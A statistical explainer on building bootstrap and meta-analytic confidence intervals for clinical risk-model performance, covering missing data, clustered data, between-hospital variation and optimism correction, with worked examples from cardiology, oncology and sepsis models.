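The unweighted C-index fell even though these samples were not matched on any other characteristic. One likely reason is that the C-index, unlike the AUC at a fixed horizon, also compares cases with each other. *Derivation and assessment of risk prediction models using case-cohort data* (2013) found a similar bias in a related design, where pairs of cases are over-represented and harder to rank correctly.

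A case–control study can also give a much higher AUC than a cohort study. In *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations* (2026), neural networks had an average AUC of 0.70 with a cohort design and 0.85 with a case–control design in the same health system. The ratio of cases to controls cannot explain a gap this large. More likely, the patients or periods selected for the case–control design were easier to tell apart. If so, 0.85 would be a poor guide to performance in ordinary patients.

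### Missing predictors

A model cannot calculate a person's risk if a predictor it uses, such as blood pressure, is missing. Leaving out everyone with a missing value wastes data and can bias the results. Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues simulated breast cancer patients with missing predictors in *Combining missing data imputation and internal validation in clinical risk prediction models* (2024). Leaving out patients with missing values always gave more biased AUCs and Brier scores than imputation (filling in missing values with estimates). In the worst case, with 750 patients and six incomplete predictors, it left too few patients to fit the model in 57.7% of the simulated datasets.

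How to impute missing values depends on the study's purpose. If doctors will use the model on patients with missing values, the imputation rule is part of the model and cannot use the outcome, which is not yet known. Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, tested such rules for predicting bloodstream infections in patients with central venous catheters. They fitted each rule on training data and applied it unchanged to other patients. Including which values were missing as model inputs worked best, with an average AUC of up to 0.782, compared with 0.768 for estimating the values by regression. They caution that this advantage may disappear if hospitals change which tests they record.

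To estimate how the model performs with complete predictors, analysts usually impute missing values within the validation sample. They use multiple imputation, creating several completed datasets whose imputed values vary randomly and averaging the results. The imputation normally uses the outcome, because leaving it out would weaken the relationship between the predictors and the event.

The order of imputing and resampling then matters. Bartlett and Hughes (2019), in *Bootstrap Inference for Multiple Imputation under Uncongeniality and Misspecification*, compared the options in simulations. In one scenario, the imputation wrongly assumed that measurements varied equally in men and women. In the other, the analysis included only men but the imputation used everyone and ignored sex. The table shows the coverage of 95% percentile intervals:

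| Method | Unequal variation | Men only |
|---|---|---|
| Impute ten times, then resample each dataset | 89.2% | 97.7% |
| Resample, then impute ten times | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| Resample, then impute once | 97.7% | 98.4% |

The tests covered intervals for a regression coefficient, but the reasoning also applies to performance measures. Resampling before imputing repeats the whole analysis, including the imputation, so it captures how the result would vary between studies. Imputing only once per resample adds random noise that makes the interval too wide. Using ten imputations per resample would divide the variance of that noise by ten.

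The drawback is computing time, since 1,000 resamples with ten imputations each require 10,000 completed datasets. Bartlett and Hughes recommend a faster method by von Hippel and Bartlett that needs only two imputations per resample. This method estimates and subtracts the imputation noise, but it gives a symmetric interval instead of a percentile one.

### What each resample must repeat

The percentile interval is still the middle 95% of the resampled values, but each resample has to repeat every step that used the validation data:

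```
for b = 1 to B:
    draw people with replacement, following the sampling design
    impute missing predictors and recalculate p   # if imputed from this sample
    recalculate the sampling weights
    re-estimate G and the censoring weights
    re-estimate the event rate                    # Kaplan–Meier or Aalen–Johansen
    calculate the AUC, E/O ratio and Brier score with these weights
```

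Each person must also keep their own follow-up time and sampling stratum. If a published rule filled in the missing predictors, the predicted risks are fixed and the imputation step is omitted.

Reusing the original Kaplan–Meier estimate in every resample would be a serious mistake. In the 1,000-person example, the model expects 100 events in every resample, so also fixing the estimated number of events at 100 would give an interval of zero width. Reusing the original censoring weights matters less, and in the example would raise the standard error of the estimated number of events only from 11.0 to 11.1. Huang shows that re-estimating sampling probabilities from the data can also make the AUC estimate more precise, even when the true probabilities are known.

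For nested case–control studies, Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues recommend resampling case–control pairs, so that each resample has the same design as the study. This suits the AUC, but like stratified resampling it fixes the number of cases, which makes the interval for the E/O ratio too narrow. In their results, the weighted O/E ratio ranged from 1.53 to 1.84 across nested samples from the same cohort, while the full cohort's interval was wider, 1.42 to 1.93. Combining the variation between nested samples with the uncertainty in the full cohort gives an interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.0 for a single nested study, or 0.50 to 0.71 as an E/O ratio.

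If the controls are a random sample within known strata, it is better to resample the whole cohort, including people whose expensive predictors were not measured. The number of cases then varies as it would in a new study. In each stratum, the analyst recalculates the weight as the number of controls in the resample divided by the number of those controls with the expensive predictors measured.

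## How do intervals change when people come from families, hospitals or countries?

The bootstrap described so far treats each person as an independent draw from the population. This is wrong for sisters in a breast cancer study, who share genes and often habits, and for patients of the same hospital, who go through similar healthcare processes (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*). Statisticians call such groups clusters.

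If a hospital's patients are sicker than the model's predictors show, the model will underestimate risk for most of them. After the first 99 patients from that hospital, the hundredth adds little new information, and a patient from another hospital would add more.

The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how alike the members of a cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical. With $m$ people in each cluster, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent people by this factor:

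$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

Suppose a model gives 2,000 patients a risk of 10% each, and 200 of them have the event. The patients come from 20 hospitals, 100 from each, and $\rho$ is 0.02. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02, or 2.98, so the 2,000 patients provide as much information as 671 unrelated people. The binomial formula gives an interval of 0.88 to 1.14 for the E/O ratio. Multiplying the standard error by $\sqrt{2.98}$ widens it to 0.80 to 1.25. However many patients are recruited, 20 hospitals cannot provide more information than 20/0.02, or 1,000, unrelated people. Families have a smaller effect because they have few members. For pairs of sisters with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is only 1.1.

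The interval depends on the correlation between people's contributions to the measure, not between their outcomes. If hospitals differ only in predictors that the model includes, such as age, this correlation stays low for the E/O ratio.

### Resampling whole clusters

The cluster bootstrap accounts for these correlations without requiring an estimate of $\rho$. It draws hospitals instead of patients:

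```
for b = 1 to B:
    chosen = k hospitals drawn from the k hospitals with replacement
    data   = all patients of each chosen hospital
             (a hospital drawn twice contributes its patients twice)
    calculate the AUC, E/O ratio and Brier score on data

interval = 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each measure
```

Members of a cluster stay together in each resample. Resampling patients within the chosen hospitals as well would count the patients' chance variation twice. If families are grouped within hospitals, the analyst should draw hospitals, the larger unit.

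In the simulations reported in *Composite empirical likelihood for multisample clustered data* (2016), confidence intervals for quantiles had coverage far below 95% when they ignored clusters, while cluster-bootstrap intervals had coverage much closer to 95%. Intervals for the AUC that ignore clusters can fail for the same reason.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of an AI model, calculates most of its intervals from 10,000 cluster resamples. For one result, the researchers had not kept the separate judgements of 670 generated answers, so they calculated an ordinary interval using the number of prompts, 52, as the sample size. This is cautious because it treats all answers to the same prompt as identical.

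### When there are few clusters

Suppose researchers test a model for a rare event in six hospitals and observe 100 events in each. The hospitals' E/O ratios are 0.70, 0.80, 0.95, 1.05, 1.25 and 1.40. If the model were calibrated everywhere, each ratio would usually fall between 0.82 and 1.22, but four of the six are outside that range. In total, the model predicted 615 events and 600 occurred, which gives an overall ratio of 1.03.

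| Method | 95% interval for the overall E/O |
|---|---|
| Resample patients | 0.95 to 1.11 |
| Resample hospitals | 0.83 to 1.22 |
| Leave out each hospital in turn, *t* distribution | 0.78 to 1.35 |

Resampling hospitals more than doubles the width of the interval, but it is still too narrow. Six hospitals can form only 462 different resamples. These vary around the six hospitals' own average, which understates how far hospitals vary around the true one. The percentile method also ignores the uncertainty in estimating that variation from six hospitals. For clusters of equal size whose averages are normally distributed, the shortfall is:

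| Clusters | Percentile interval too narrow by | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 87% |
| 10 | 18% | 90% |
| 20 | 9% | 93% |
| 50 | 3% | 94% |

Coverage can be worse if one hospital supplies most of the patients.

The last method in the comparison of intervals corrects for both problems. Leave out each of the $k$ hospitals in turn, recalculate the measure as $\hat\theta_{(j)}$, and call the average of these values $\bar\theta$. Then

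$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{k}\sum_j(\hat\theta_{(j)}-\bar\theta)^2}$$

and the interval is $\hat\theta\pm t_{k-1}\,\mathrm{SE}$, where $t_{k-1}$ is 2.57 for six hospitals instead of the usual 1.96. The calculation works best on the log of the E/O ratio or the log-odds (logit) of the AUC. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) finds that intervals of this kind often have much better coverage for regression coefficients.

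Economists often use the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every cluster but randomly reverses the signs of its residuals (the gaps between outcomes and fitted values). *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) describes it as often much more reliable than large-sample formulas. *Randomization Inference* (2024) warns that with few clusters, the bootstrap seems to require their members to have similar characteristics. The bootstrap is designed for regression coefficients and doesn't transfer directly to the AUC.

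Researchers can't learn much about hospitals in general from only two or three, whatever method they use. They can still resample patients separately within each hospital, as long as they state that the resulting intervals apply only to those hospitals.

### Pooled and within-hospital AUCs

Data from several hospitals can give two different AUCs. A pooled AUC compares every person who had the event with every person who didn't, across all hospitals. A within-hospital AUC compares only people from the same hospital.

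Suppose a cancer centre and a local hospital each have 100 patients. At the centre, 50% of patients have cancer, and a model gives every patient a risk of 50%. At the local hospital, 10% have cancer, and the model gives every patient a risk of 10%. The AUC within each hospital is 0.5, because all of its patients have the same predicted risk. The pooled AUC is 0.74, because most people with cancer are at the centre and most people without it are at the local hospital.

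A doctor ranking patients in one clinic needs the within-hospital AUC. The pooled AUC is relevant to a regional programme that ranks patients from all hospitals together, for example to allocate a limited number of scans. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, uses the type of hospital as a predictor, which can raise its pooled AUC but cannot help rank patients within one hospital.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a more worrying case in their 2023 article on validation. A deep-learning model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers matched images with and without fractures on patient characteristics such as age and pain, and to 0.52 when they also matched on hospital factors such as the scanner model and the priority of the order. The discrimination that remained after matching on patient characteristics had come almost entirely from how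 and where staff took the images.

The pooled AUC can also be lower than the AUC within hospitals. If one hospital's equipment inflates a predictor, the model may rank all of that hospital's patients above sicker patients elsewhere, even though it ranks patients correctly within each hospital.

### What resampling one sample cannot show

A bootstrap interval from one hospital reflects only the sampling error at that hospital during the study period, because the resamples contain no data from other hospitals or later years.

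EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In an analysis of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, cited by Van Calster and colleagues, its E/O ratio nearly doubled between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died, a ratio of 1.37. By the end, the figures were 7.6% and 2.8%, a ratio of 2.71. If the operations were spread evenly over the years, a 95% interval from the first year would have been about 1.29 to 1.45, a good estimate for that year but useless as a forecast for 2011. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so anyone monitoring only the AUC would have missed the growing overprediction.

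Performance can differ just as much between studies. CRUSADE predicts major bleeding in patients with a common type of heart attack. In its first external validation, its AUC was 0.82 (0.77 to 0.87). After eight more validations, the average AUC was 0.69 (0.63 to 0.76), an interval entirely below the first. Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model*.

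### Averaging over hospitals and predicting the next one

Results from several hospitals or studies make it possible to estimate how much performance varies. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that each hospital $j$ has its own true performance, $\theta_j$, and that the study there estimates it with standard error $s_j$:

$$y_j\sim N(\theta_j,\,s_j^2),\qquad \theta_j\sim N(\theta,\,\tau^2)$$

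Here $y_j$ is the estimate from hospital $j$, $\theta$ is the average over hospitals and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true performance between them. The estimated average, $\hat\theta$, weights each hospital's estimate by $1/(s_j^2+\tau^2)$, and its standard error is one over the square root of the total weight.

In the six-hospital example, $y_j$ is the log of each E/O ratio and every $s_j$ is 0.10. The six logs have a variance of 0.069, of which 0.010 comes from sampling error. The remaining 0.059 is $\tau^2$, so $\tau$ is 0.24. The average log ratio is almost zero, with a standard error of 0.107.

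There are now two intervals to report:

$$\text{confidence interval: }\hat\theta\pm t_{k-1}\,\mathrm{SE}\qquad\text{prediction interval: }\hat\theta\pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}^2}$$

Converted back to ratios, the 95% confidence interval is 0.76 to 1.31 and the 95% prediction interval is 0.48 to 2.08. The confidence interval is for the average over all such hospitals. A hospital considering the model needs the prediction interval, which is for the true ratio at one new hospital similar to these six. Enough additional hospitals would shrink the confidence interval to almost nothing, but the prediction interval would still extend about $1.96\,\tau$ on either side of the average on the log scale, or from about 0.62 to 1.61 as a ratio.

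Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017) give these formulas in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, with a further correction to the confidence interval that makes no difference here. They also tested which scale best fits the assumption that true performance is normally distributed. In simulations with 1,000 studies of 500,000 patients each, AUCs and E/O ratios were often skewed across studies. The logit of the AUC and the log of the E/O ratio were usually much closer to normal, although some skewness remained when predictor effects varied greatly.

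The choice between the original and logit scales affects the prediction interval more than the average AUC. Snell and colleagues estimated the AUC of QRISK2, the British cardiovascular model, separately in 25 general practices. The average and its confidence interval were similar on both scales, but the prediction interval was 0.69 to 0.97 on the original scale and 0.67 to 0.92 on the logit scale.

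### ADNEX and other models across many places

*ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer* (Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues, 2024) reviews 47 external validations of the model. For the version that includes a blood marker, it pools AUCs from 21 studies of 9,202 tumours in 43 hospitals, using separate results for each hospital where possible. The average AUC was 0.93 (0.92 to 0.94), and the prediction interval for a new hospital was 0.85 to 0.98, which is good discrimination even at the lower end. The paper also estimates a 95% probability that the model would be clinically useful in a new hospital at the 10% risk threshold.

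The review could not pool calibration results because only four studies assessed calibration. The researchers rated about 90% of the validations as having a high risk of bias, often because the samples were small or the studies left out patients with missing data. In the two studies with a low risk of bias, which covered 20 hospitals, the average AUC was still 0.93, with a prediction interval of 0.87 to 0.97. This makes the discrimination result more convincing, but it doesn't show whether the risks ADNEX predicts would be too high or too low at a new hospital.

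*AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* pooled 34 reports and found an average AUC of 0.913 (0.887 to 0.933), close to ADNEX's. But the AUC varied much more than ADNEX's, with a prediction interval of 0.660 to 0.983, partly because the reports covered different models and definitions of sepsis.

Calibration usually varies more than discrimination. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study that tested a model for predicting death from covid-19 in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The AUC averaged 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. The E/O ratio, converted from O/E, averaged 1.54, with a prediction interval of 0.53 to 4.35. In a new place, the model might predict about half as many deaths as occurred, or about four times as many.

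### Is any model ever "validated"?

Van Leeuwen and colleagues measured variation between settings in 1,603 external validations of 469 cardiovascular models. The standard deviation $\tau$ of a model's true AUC between settings averaged 0.055. Even with $\tau$ at 0.05 and unlimited validations, the prediction interval for a new setting extends about 0.1 on either side of the average. EuroSCORE's AUC in the next hospital remained uncertain after 83 validations.

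Most models have far fewer external validations. Half of the 469 models had only one, which is too few to estimate $\tau$. Standard software then sets $\tau$ to zero, and the resulting prediction intervals had coverage far below 95%. Coverage came close to 95% only with five or more validations, which 15% of the models had.

The researchers' simplest remedy is to borrow the typical value from other models:

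$$\mathrm{AUC}\pm1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+0.055^2}$$

For CRUSADE's first validation, this gives a wider interval, 0.70 to 0.94 instead of 0.77 to 0.87. Five of the eight later estimates were still below 0.70, partly because CRUSADE's performance varies more than most models' and partly because its first result was unusually good. A fuller version of the method also moves the estimate towards 0.73, the average for all the models, which changes the interval to about 0.64 to 0.92.

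The value of 0.055 comes from cardiovascular models and may not suit other fields. It also fails for very high AUCs. For ADNEX's AUC of 0.93, it would give an upper limit above 1, so the logit scale is better there.

The findings, also published in *Statistics in Medicine* in 2025 as *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, support the claim that no number of validations can guarantee performance in the next setting. But validation is still useful. Riley and colleagues argue that a model that has worked in many different populations is more likely to work in an untested one, and the ADNEX results are a good example.

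### Local and repeated validation

*All models are local* (2023) proposes replacing external validation with recurrent local validation, in which each site repeatedly tests the model on its own patients. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local study before a hospital adopts a model, followed by monitoring and updating. I think external studies are still needed, because a hospital has to choose a model before it can test one, and many hospitals see too few events to rely on their own data alone.

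Tests of existing models remain rare in some fields. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026) found 336 studies (32%) that validated a model on separate data, but only two that solely validated an existing model. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, 27 of 75 studies included an external validation and three had prospective evidence. In a recent study, *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk*, a Latin American heart surgery centre 2,600 metres above sea level checked the discrimination and O/E ratio of existing models on its own patients.

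A small hospital can combine its own result with results from elsewhere. Suppose a seventh hospital tests the model from the six-hospital example and finds an E/O ratio of 1.60 (interval 1.08 to 2.37) with only 25 events. Based on the other six hospitals, we would expect a new hospital's log ratio to be near zero, with a variance of 0.070. The local log ratio has a sampling variance of 0.040. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives the local result 64% of the weight and a combined ratio of 1.35 (0.99 to 1.84). With 400 local events, the local result would get about 97% of the weight.

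## How should the interval be built when the model was fitted to the same data?

The intervals so far are for a finished model tested on new people. Many studies have no new people, so researchers test the model on the data they used to fit it. Performance measured this way includes optimism, because the coefficients also fit chance patterns in the sample.

In *Events per variable (EPV) and the relative performance of different strategies*, Austin and Steyerberg (2017) measured optimism using records of 16,237 Canadian patients admitted to hospital with heart failure. They drew random samples, fitted a ten-predictor model of death within a year to each, and tested it on the remaining patients. With 100 deaths in the sample (10 events per predictor), the average AUC was 0.763 in the sample and 0.725 in the remaining patients. With 1,000 deaths (100 events per predictor), the averages were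 0.746 and 0.741.

### Why the E/O ratio is always 1

For the E/O ratio, apparent performance carries no information at all. Maximum likelihood chooses the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. At that point the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the intercept is zero:

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\beta_0}=\sum_i(y_i-p_i)=0$$

So $E$ equals $O$ exactly, even if the model has the wrong predictors or the wrong form. In the sample of 2,188 heart-attack patients from the first section, 135 died, and any logistic regression fitted to them this way predicts 135 deaths. If a resample has 150 deaths, a model refitted to it predicts 150. The ratio is 1 in every resample, so its percentile interval runs from 1 to 1.

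The equations for the other coefficients also make $E$ equal $O$ within subgroups, such as men and women if the model includes sex. Together, these equations fix the calibration slope at 1.

### Harrell's optimism correction

The usual remedy, Harrell's bias correction, estimates the optimism and subtracts it. It treats the original sample as the population and each resample as a study:

1. Fit the model to the original sample and calculate its apparent performance, $\hat\theta_{\text{app}}$.
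2. Draw a resample and build a new model on it, using the same modelling steps.
3. Measure the new model's performance on the resample, $\hat\theta_{b,\text{boot}}$.
4. Apply the new model, unchanged, to the original sample and measure its performance there, $\hat\theta_{b,\text{orig}}$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 $B$ times and subtract the average difference from the apparent performance:

$$\hat\theta=\hat\theta_{\text{app}}-\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\hat\theta_{b,\text{boot}}-\hat\theta_{b,\text{orig}}\right)$$

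For the Brier score, the average difference is usually negative, so subtracting it makes the score higher and therefore worse. A few hundred resamples are enough for the estimate itself. Austin and Steyerberg got almost the same AUCs with 100 resamples as with 500.

Takano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models*, applied the correction to two models of the heart-attack data:

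| Measure | 8 predictors, apparent | 8 predictors, corrected | 17 predictors, apparent | 17 predictors, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.832 | 0.811 |
| Brier score | 0.0504 | 0.0514 | 0.0493 | 0.0513 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.949 | 1 | 0.901 |

The larger model's apparent AUC is 0.013 higher than the smaller model's, but the difference falls to 0.002 after correction for optimism. The nine extra predictors therefore added almost nothing to discrimination.

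### The 0.632 and 0.632+ estimators

Step 4 tests the new model partly on people who were used to fit it, so Harrell's correction can be too small. The chance that a given person is missing from a resample is $(1-1/n)^n$, which approaches $e^{-1}$, or 0.368, in large samples. About 63.2% of the people in the test were therefore also used in the fit.

The 0.632 estimator tests each new model only on the people missing from its resample. The average of these results, $\hat\theta_{\text{out}}$, tends to be too pessimistic, because each model learned from only about 63% of the people. The estimator therefore mixes it with the apparent performance:

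$$\hat\theta_{0.632}=0.368\,\hat\theta_{\text{app}}+0.632\,\hat\theta_{\text{out}}$$

The .632 estimator fails when a model overfits badly. For example, if the predictors are pure noise, the apparent AUC might be 0.80 and the AUC among people left out of the bootstrap samples 0.50. The estimator would then give 0.368 × 0.80 + 0.632 × 0.50 = 0.61, although the true AUC is 0.50.

The 0.632+ estimator corrects this by first calculating how badly the model overfits. Let $\gamma$ be the performance expected if predictions and outcomes were unrelated, which is 0.5 for the AUC. Then

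$$R=\frac{\hat\theta_{\text{out}}-\hat\theta_{\text{app}}}{\gamma-\hat\theta_{\text{app}}},\qquad w=\frac{0.632}{1-0.368R},\qquad \hat\theta_{0.632+}=(1-w)\,\hat\theta_{\text{app}}+w\,\hat\theta_{\text{out}}$$

For the noise model, $R$ and $w$ are both 1 and the estimate is 0.50, as it should be. Without overfitting, $R$ is 0 and the estimate equals the 0.632 estimate. The choice of method made little difference in the heart-attack data, where Noma, Shinozaki and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence intervals of prediction accuracy measures for multivariable prediction models*, obtained AUCs of 0.811, 0.811 and 0.810 for the 17-predictor model with the three methods.

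### Every modelling step belongs in the loop

Suppose a study measures 100 blood markers, all unrelated to the event, in 100 people with the event and 100 without it. Each marker's true AUC is 0.50 and its estimate has a standard error of about 0.04, so the best of the 100 will have an apparent AUC of about 0.61. If the analyst chooses that marker and then bootstraps a model containing only that marker, the estimated optimism is close to zero and the "corrected" AUC stays at about 0.61. If the analyst instead chooses the best marker again in every resample, the correction lowers the AUC to about 0.53.

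The bootstrap must repeat the selection, which produced nearly all of the optimism. It must also repeat any other step that used the data, such as tuning or imputation. In the manual for *pminternal*, an R package that automates the correction, Rhodes (2025) tells users that the fitted model or function they supply must include the whole procedure.

Papers differ in how much of the model-building they repeat. *Prediction of pulmonary infection during chemotherapy in non-small cell lung cancer* repeated both the screening and the selection of predictors in each of 1,000 resamples, and counted how often each predictor was chosen. *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures* refitted its model 200 times but kept the tuning settings from the original data, and for this reason describes its estimate as a lower bound on the optimism.

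Some modelling steps are hard to repeat in every bootstrap sample. For example, an analyst may look at a graph and decide that the effect of age is curved, and it is impractical to do that 1,000 times. Austin and Steyerberg accept this as a limitation of the bootstrap.

### Shifted and two-stage intervals

According to Noma and colleagues, most published papers that correct the AUC for optimism leave its interval uncorrected. These are the options for the 17-predictor model:

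| Method | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeLong, treating the model as fixed | 0.832 | 0.796 to 0.867 |
| Percentiles of refitted models' apparent AUCs | 0.832 | 0.803 to 0.874 |
| Location-shifted | 0.811 | 0.782 to 0.853 |
| Two-stage | 0.811 | 0.782 to 0.858 |

The DeLong interval is centred on an AUC that is too high. Refitting the model in each resample and taking percentiles of its apparent AUC makes this worse. The original sample already contains chance patterns that raise the apparent AUC, and each refitted model also fits the chance patterns of its own resample. Optimism therefore enters the interval twice, much as bias entered the percentile interval for the expected calibration error twice.

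The location-shifted interval subtracts the estimated optimism, here 0.021, from both ends of the second interval. This needs no extra computation, but the second interval contains the optimism twice and the shift removes it only once, so the shifted interval extends 0.042 above the corrected AUC but only 0.029 below it. It also ignores the uncertainty in the correction.

To build the two-stage interval, the analyst draws a resample of the data, carries out the whole optimism correction on it using further resamples of that resample, and records the corrected AUC. The analyst repeats this many times and uses percentiles of the corrected AUCs as the ends of the interval.

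Noma and colleagues tested these intervals in 56 scenarios based on the heart-attack data. They varied the events per predictor (1 to 40), the event rate, the number of predictors and the strength of their effects. In each scenario they simulated 1,000 studies and compared the intervals with the AUC in 500,000 new simulated patients. Both uncorrected methods had coverage below 95% in most scenarios, especially with few events per predictor.

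The shifted interval had good coverage with 20 or more events per predictor and acceptable coverage with 10, but its coverage was much too low with 1 or 3. The two-stage interval had coverage close to 95% in every scenario with at least 3 events per predictor. With 1 event per predictor, it was reliable only when it used the 0.632+ estimator.

The two-stage interval is slow to compute. Noma and colleagues used 2,000 resamples at each stage for the heart-attack data, or four million refits, which would take 46 days at one second per fit. Their appendix shows that 100 or 200 inner resamples are enough, because the inner stage only estimates an average, while the outer stage needs at least 1,000 to estimate percentiles. *Development and internal validation of a parsimonious model for neurological deterioration*, a study of stroke patients, used 1,000 outer and 100 inner resamples, which would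 take 28 hours at the same speed.

### Why a shifted interval can have 0% coverage

In *Bootstrap Confidence Limits for Bootstrap Overfitting-Corrected Model Performance* (2025), the statistician Frank Harrell tested faster intervals in a harder setting. He simulated 5,000 studies of 200 people, about half of whom had the event. Each model had 15 predictors, only one of which had a real effect. $D_{xy}$ is a rank measure equal to $2\,\mathrm{AUC}-1$.

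| Measure | Coverage, shifted interval | Coverage, Harrell's interval |
|---|---|---|
| $D_{xy}$ | 65% | 85% |
| Brier score | 70% | 95% |
| Calibration slope | 0% | 96% |

For $D_{xy}$, 35.0% of the shifted intervals lay entirely above the true value and 0.1% entirely below it. For the Brier score, nearly all the intervals that missed the true value were below it. Both errors make the model look better than it is, as the remaining optimism would.

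The 0% coverage has a different cause. A refitted logistic regression has a calibration slope of exactly 1 in its own resample, so the percentiles are all 1. If the estimated optimism is 0.32, the shifted interval runs from 0.68 to 0.68, and a single point almost never equals the true slope. The shifted interval for the E/O ratio also collapses to a point. Rhodes's manual describes shifted intervals as "meaningless" for the calibration slope and intercept, although the software still calculates them.

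Harrell's interval combines the two results from each resample as $\hat\theta_{b,\text{boot}}-1.25\,\hat\theta_{b,\text{orig}}$. He calculates an upper standard deviation from the values above their average and a lower one from those below it. The lower limit is the corrected estimate minus 1.96 times the upper standard deviation, and the upper limit is the corrected estimate plus 1.96 times the lower one. The interval has a sensible width for the slope because the refitted model's slope in the original sample varies across resamples.

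Harrell chose this method, including the weight of 1.25, because it had the best overall coverage of the 27 he tried in this simulation, so its coverage could be worse elsewhere. Takano and colleagues show that with a weight of 1.25, 95% intervals for the slope have about 98.6% coverage in large samples, and they recommend a weight of 1.

### The final model or the average model?

The two-stage interval doesn't solve the problem with calibration either. For the 17-predictor model, it puts the slope between 0.877 and 0.924, which looks very narrow for a study with 135 deaths. In simulations by Takano and colleagues, the interval's coverage for calibration measures fell as samples grew, reaching about 15–20% with 40 events per predictor.

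The interval is narrow because the corrected slope in each outer resample is 1 minus the average optimism, which hardly changes from one resample to the next. It shows how precisely the study estimates the average slope of all models that could be built this way. A doctor who uses the published equation needs to know the slope of that one model, which can be much further from the average than the interval's limits are.

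The distinction matters less for the AUC and the Brier score. Fitting puts the coefficients close to the values that perform best, and small errors barely change performance near a maximum or minimum. Models fitted to different large samples therefore have nearly the same AUC. Their calibration slopes and E/O ratios vary more because they change in proportion to the errors.

Takano and colleagues propose an interval for the final model that requires no refits beyond those in Harrell's correction. Instead of the average optimism, it subtracts each resample's own optimism from the apparent performance:

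$$D_b=\hat\theta_{\text{app}}-\left(\hat\theta_{b,\text{boot}}-\hat\theta_{b,\text{orig}}\right)$$

The ends of the interval are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of $D_b$. This follows the plug-in principle. The unknown error is the gap between the model's performance in its sample and in the population, and the bootstrap imitates it with the gap between a refitted model's performance in its resample and in the original sample. A slower version also re-estimates the optimism inside each resample. For the 17-predictor model, the results are:

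| Interval | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.783 to 0.856 | 0.877 to 0.924 |
| Percentiles of $D_b$ | 0.777 to 0.845 | 0.763 to 1.053 |
| Slower, nested version | 0.776 to 0.848 | 0.755 to 1.053 |

With at least 10 events per predictor, both new intervals generally had coverage close to 95%, although the faster one's coverage fell to about 90% for calibration in one setting with weak predictors. With fewer events, the nested version was more reliable for the AUC. For an ordinary logistic regression with enough events, the percentiles of $D_b$ are a sensible default, since the same refits can be used for every measure. But the theory and simulations cover only models with a fixed list of predictors and no penalty, so it is uncertain how well the method works after variable selection or tuning.

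It also gives the E/O ratio an interval of nonzero width. The apparent ratio is 1 in the sample and in every resample, so $D_b$ is the refitted model's ratio in the original sample. Takano and colleagues report an interval of −0.195 to 0.198 for the calibration intercept with the slope fixed at 1, which corresponds to an E/O ratio of about 0.85 to 1.17. If the 2,188 patients included unusually many deaths, the model overestimates the population's death rate, and the interval shows how large that error could be. The interval is centred near 1 by construction, so it can't be used to detect miscalibration.

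### Split samples

A simpler approach is to fit the model to a random half of the data and test it on the other half. The intervals for a fixed model then apply without correction, and the analyst can use judgement while building the model.

Splitting the sample leaves only half the data for fitting the model and half for evaluating it. In the heart-failure study, the split-sample AUC was too low by 0.034 on average with 5 events per predictor and by 0.009 with 20. It also varied more between samples than any other estimate. Its mean squared error was larger than that of the uncorrected apparent AUC, while the bootstrap-corrected AUC had the smallest. Austin and Steyerberg conclude that splitting the sample in half is about as bad as collecting half as many patients.

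Testing on half as many people makes the interval about 1.4 times as wide, or about 0.10 instead of 0.07 for the heart-attack data. If the researchers then refit the model to everyone's data before publishing it, the interval describes the earlier fit rather than the published model.

### Cross-validation

Cross-validation wastes less data. The analyst divides the sample into, for example, ten parts, called folds, and predicts each person's risk with a model fitted to the nine folds that exclude that person. The mean squared error of these predictions is the cross-validated Brier score. The fixed-model formula for its standard error assumes that all the predictions come from one model, but here they come from ten.

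A confidence interval from cross-validation can be far too narrow if its formula treats errors in different folds as independent. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated studies of 90 people with 1,000 predictors, four of which had an effect, and estimated the share of people a penalised logistic regression would misclassify. The 90% intervals missed the true value 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time. The errors are correlated because, with ten folds, each person is used to test one model and fit the other nine.

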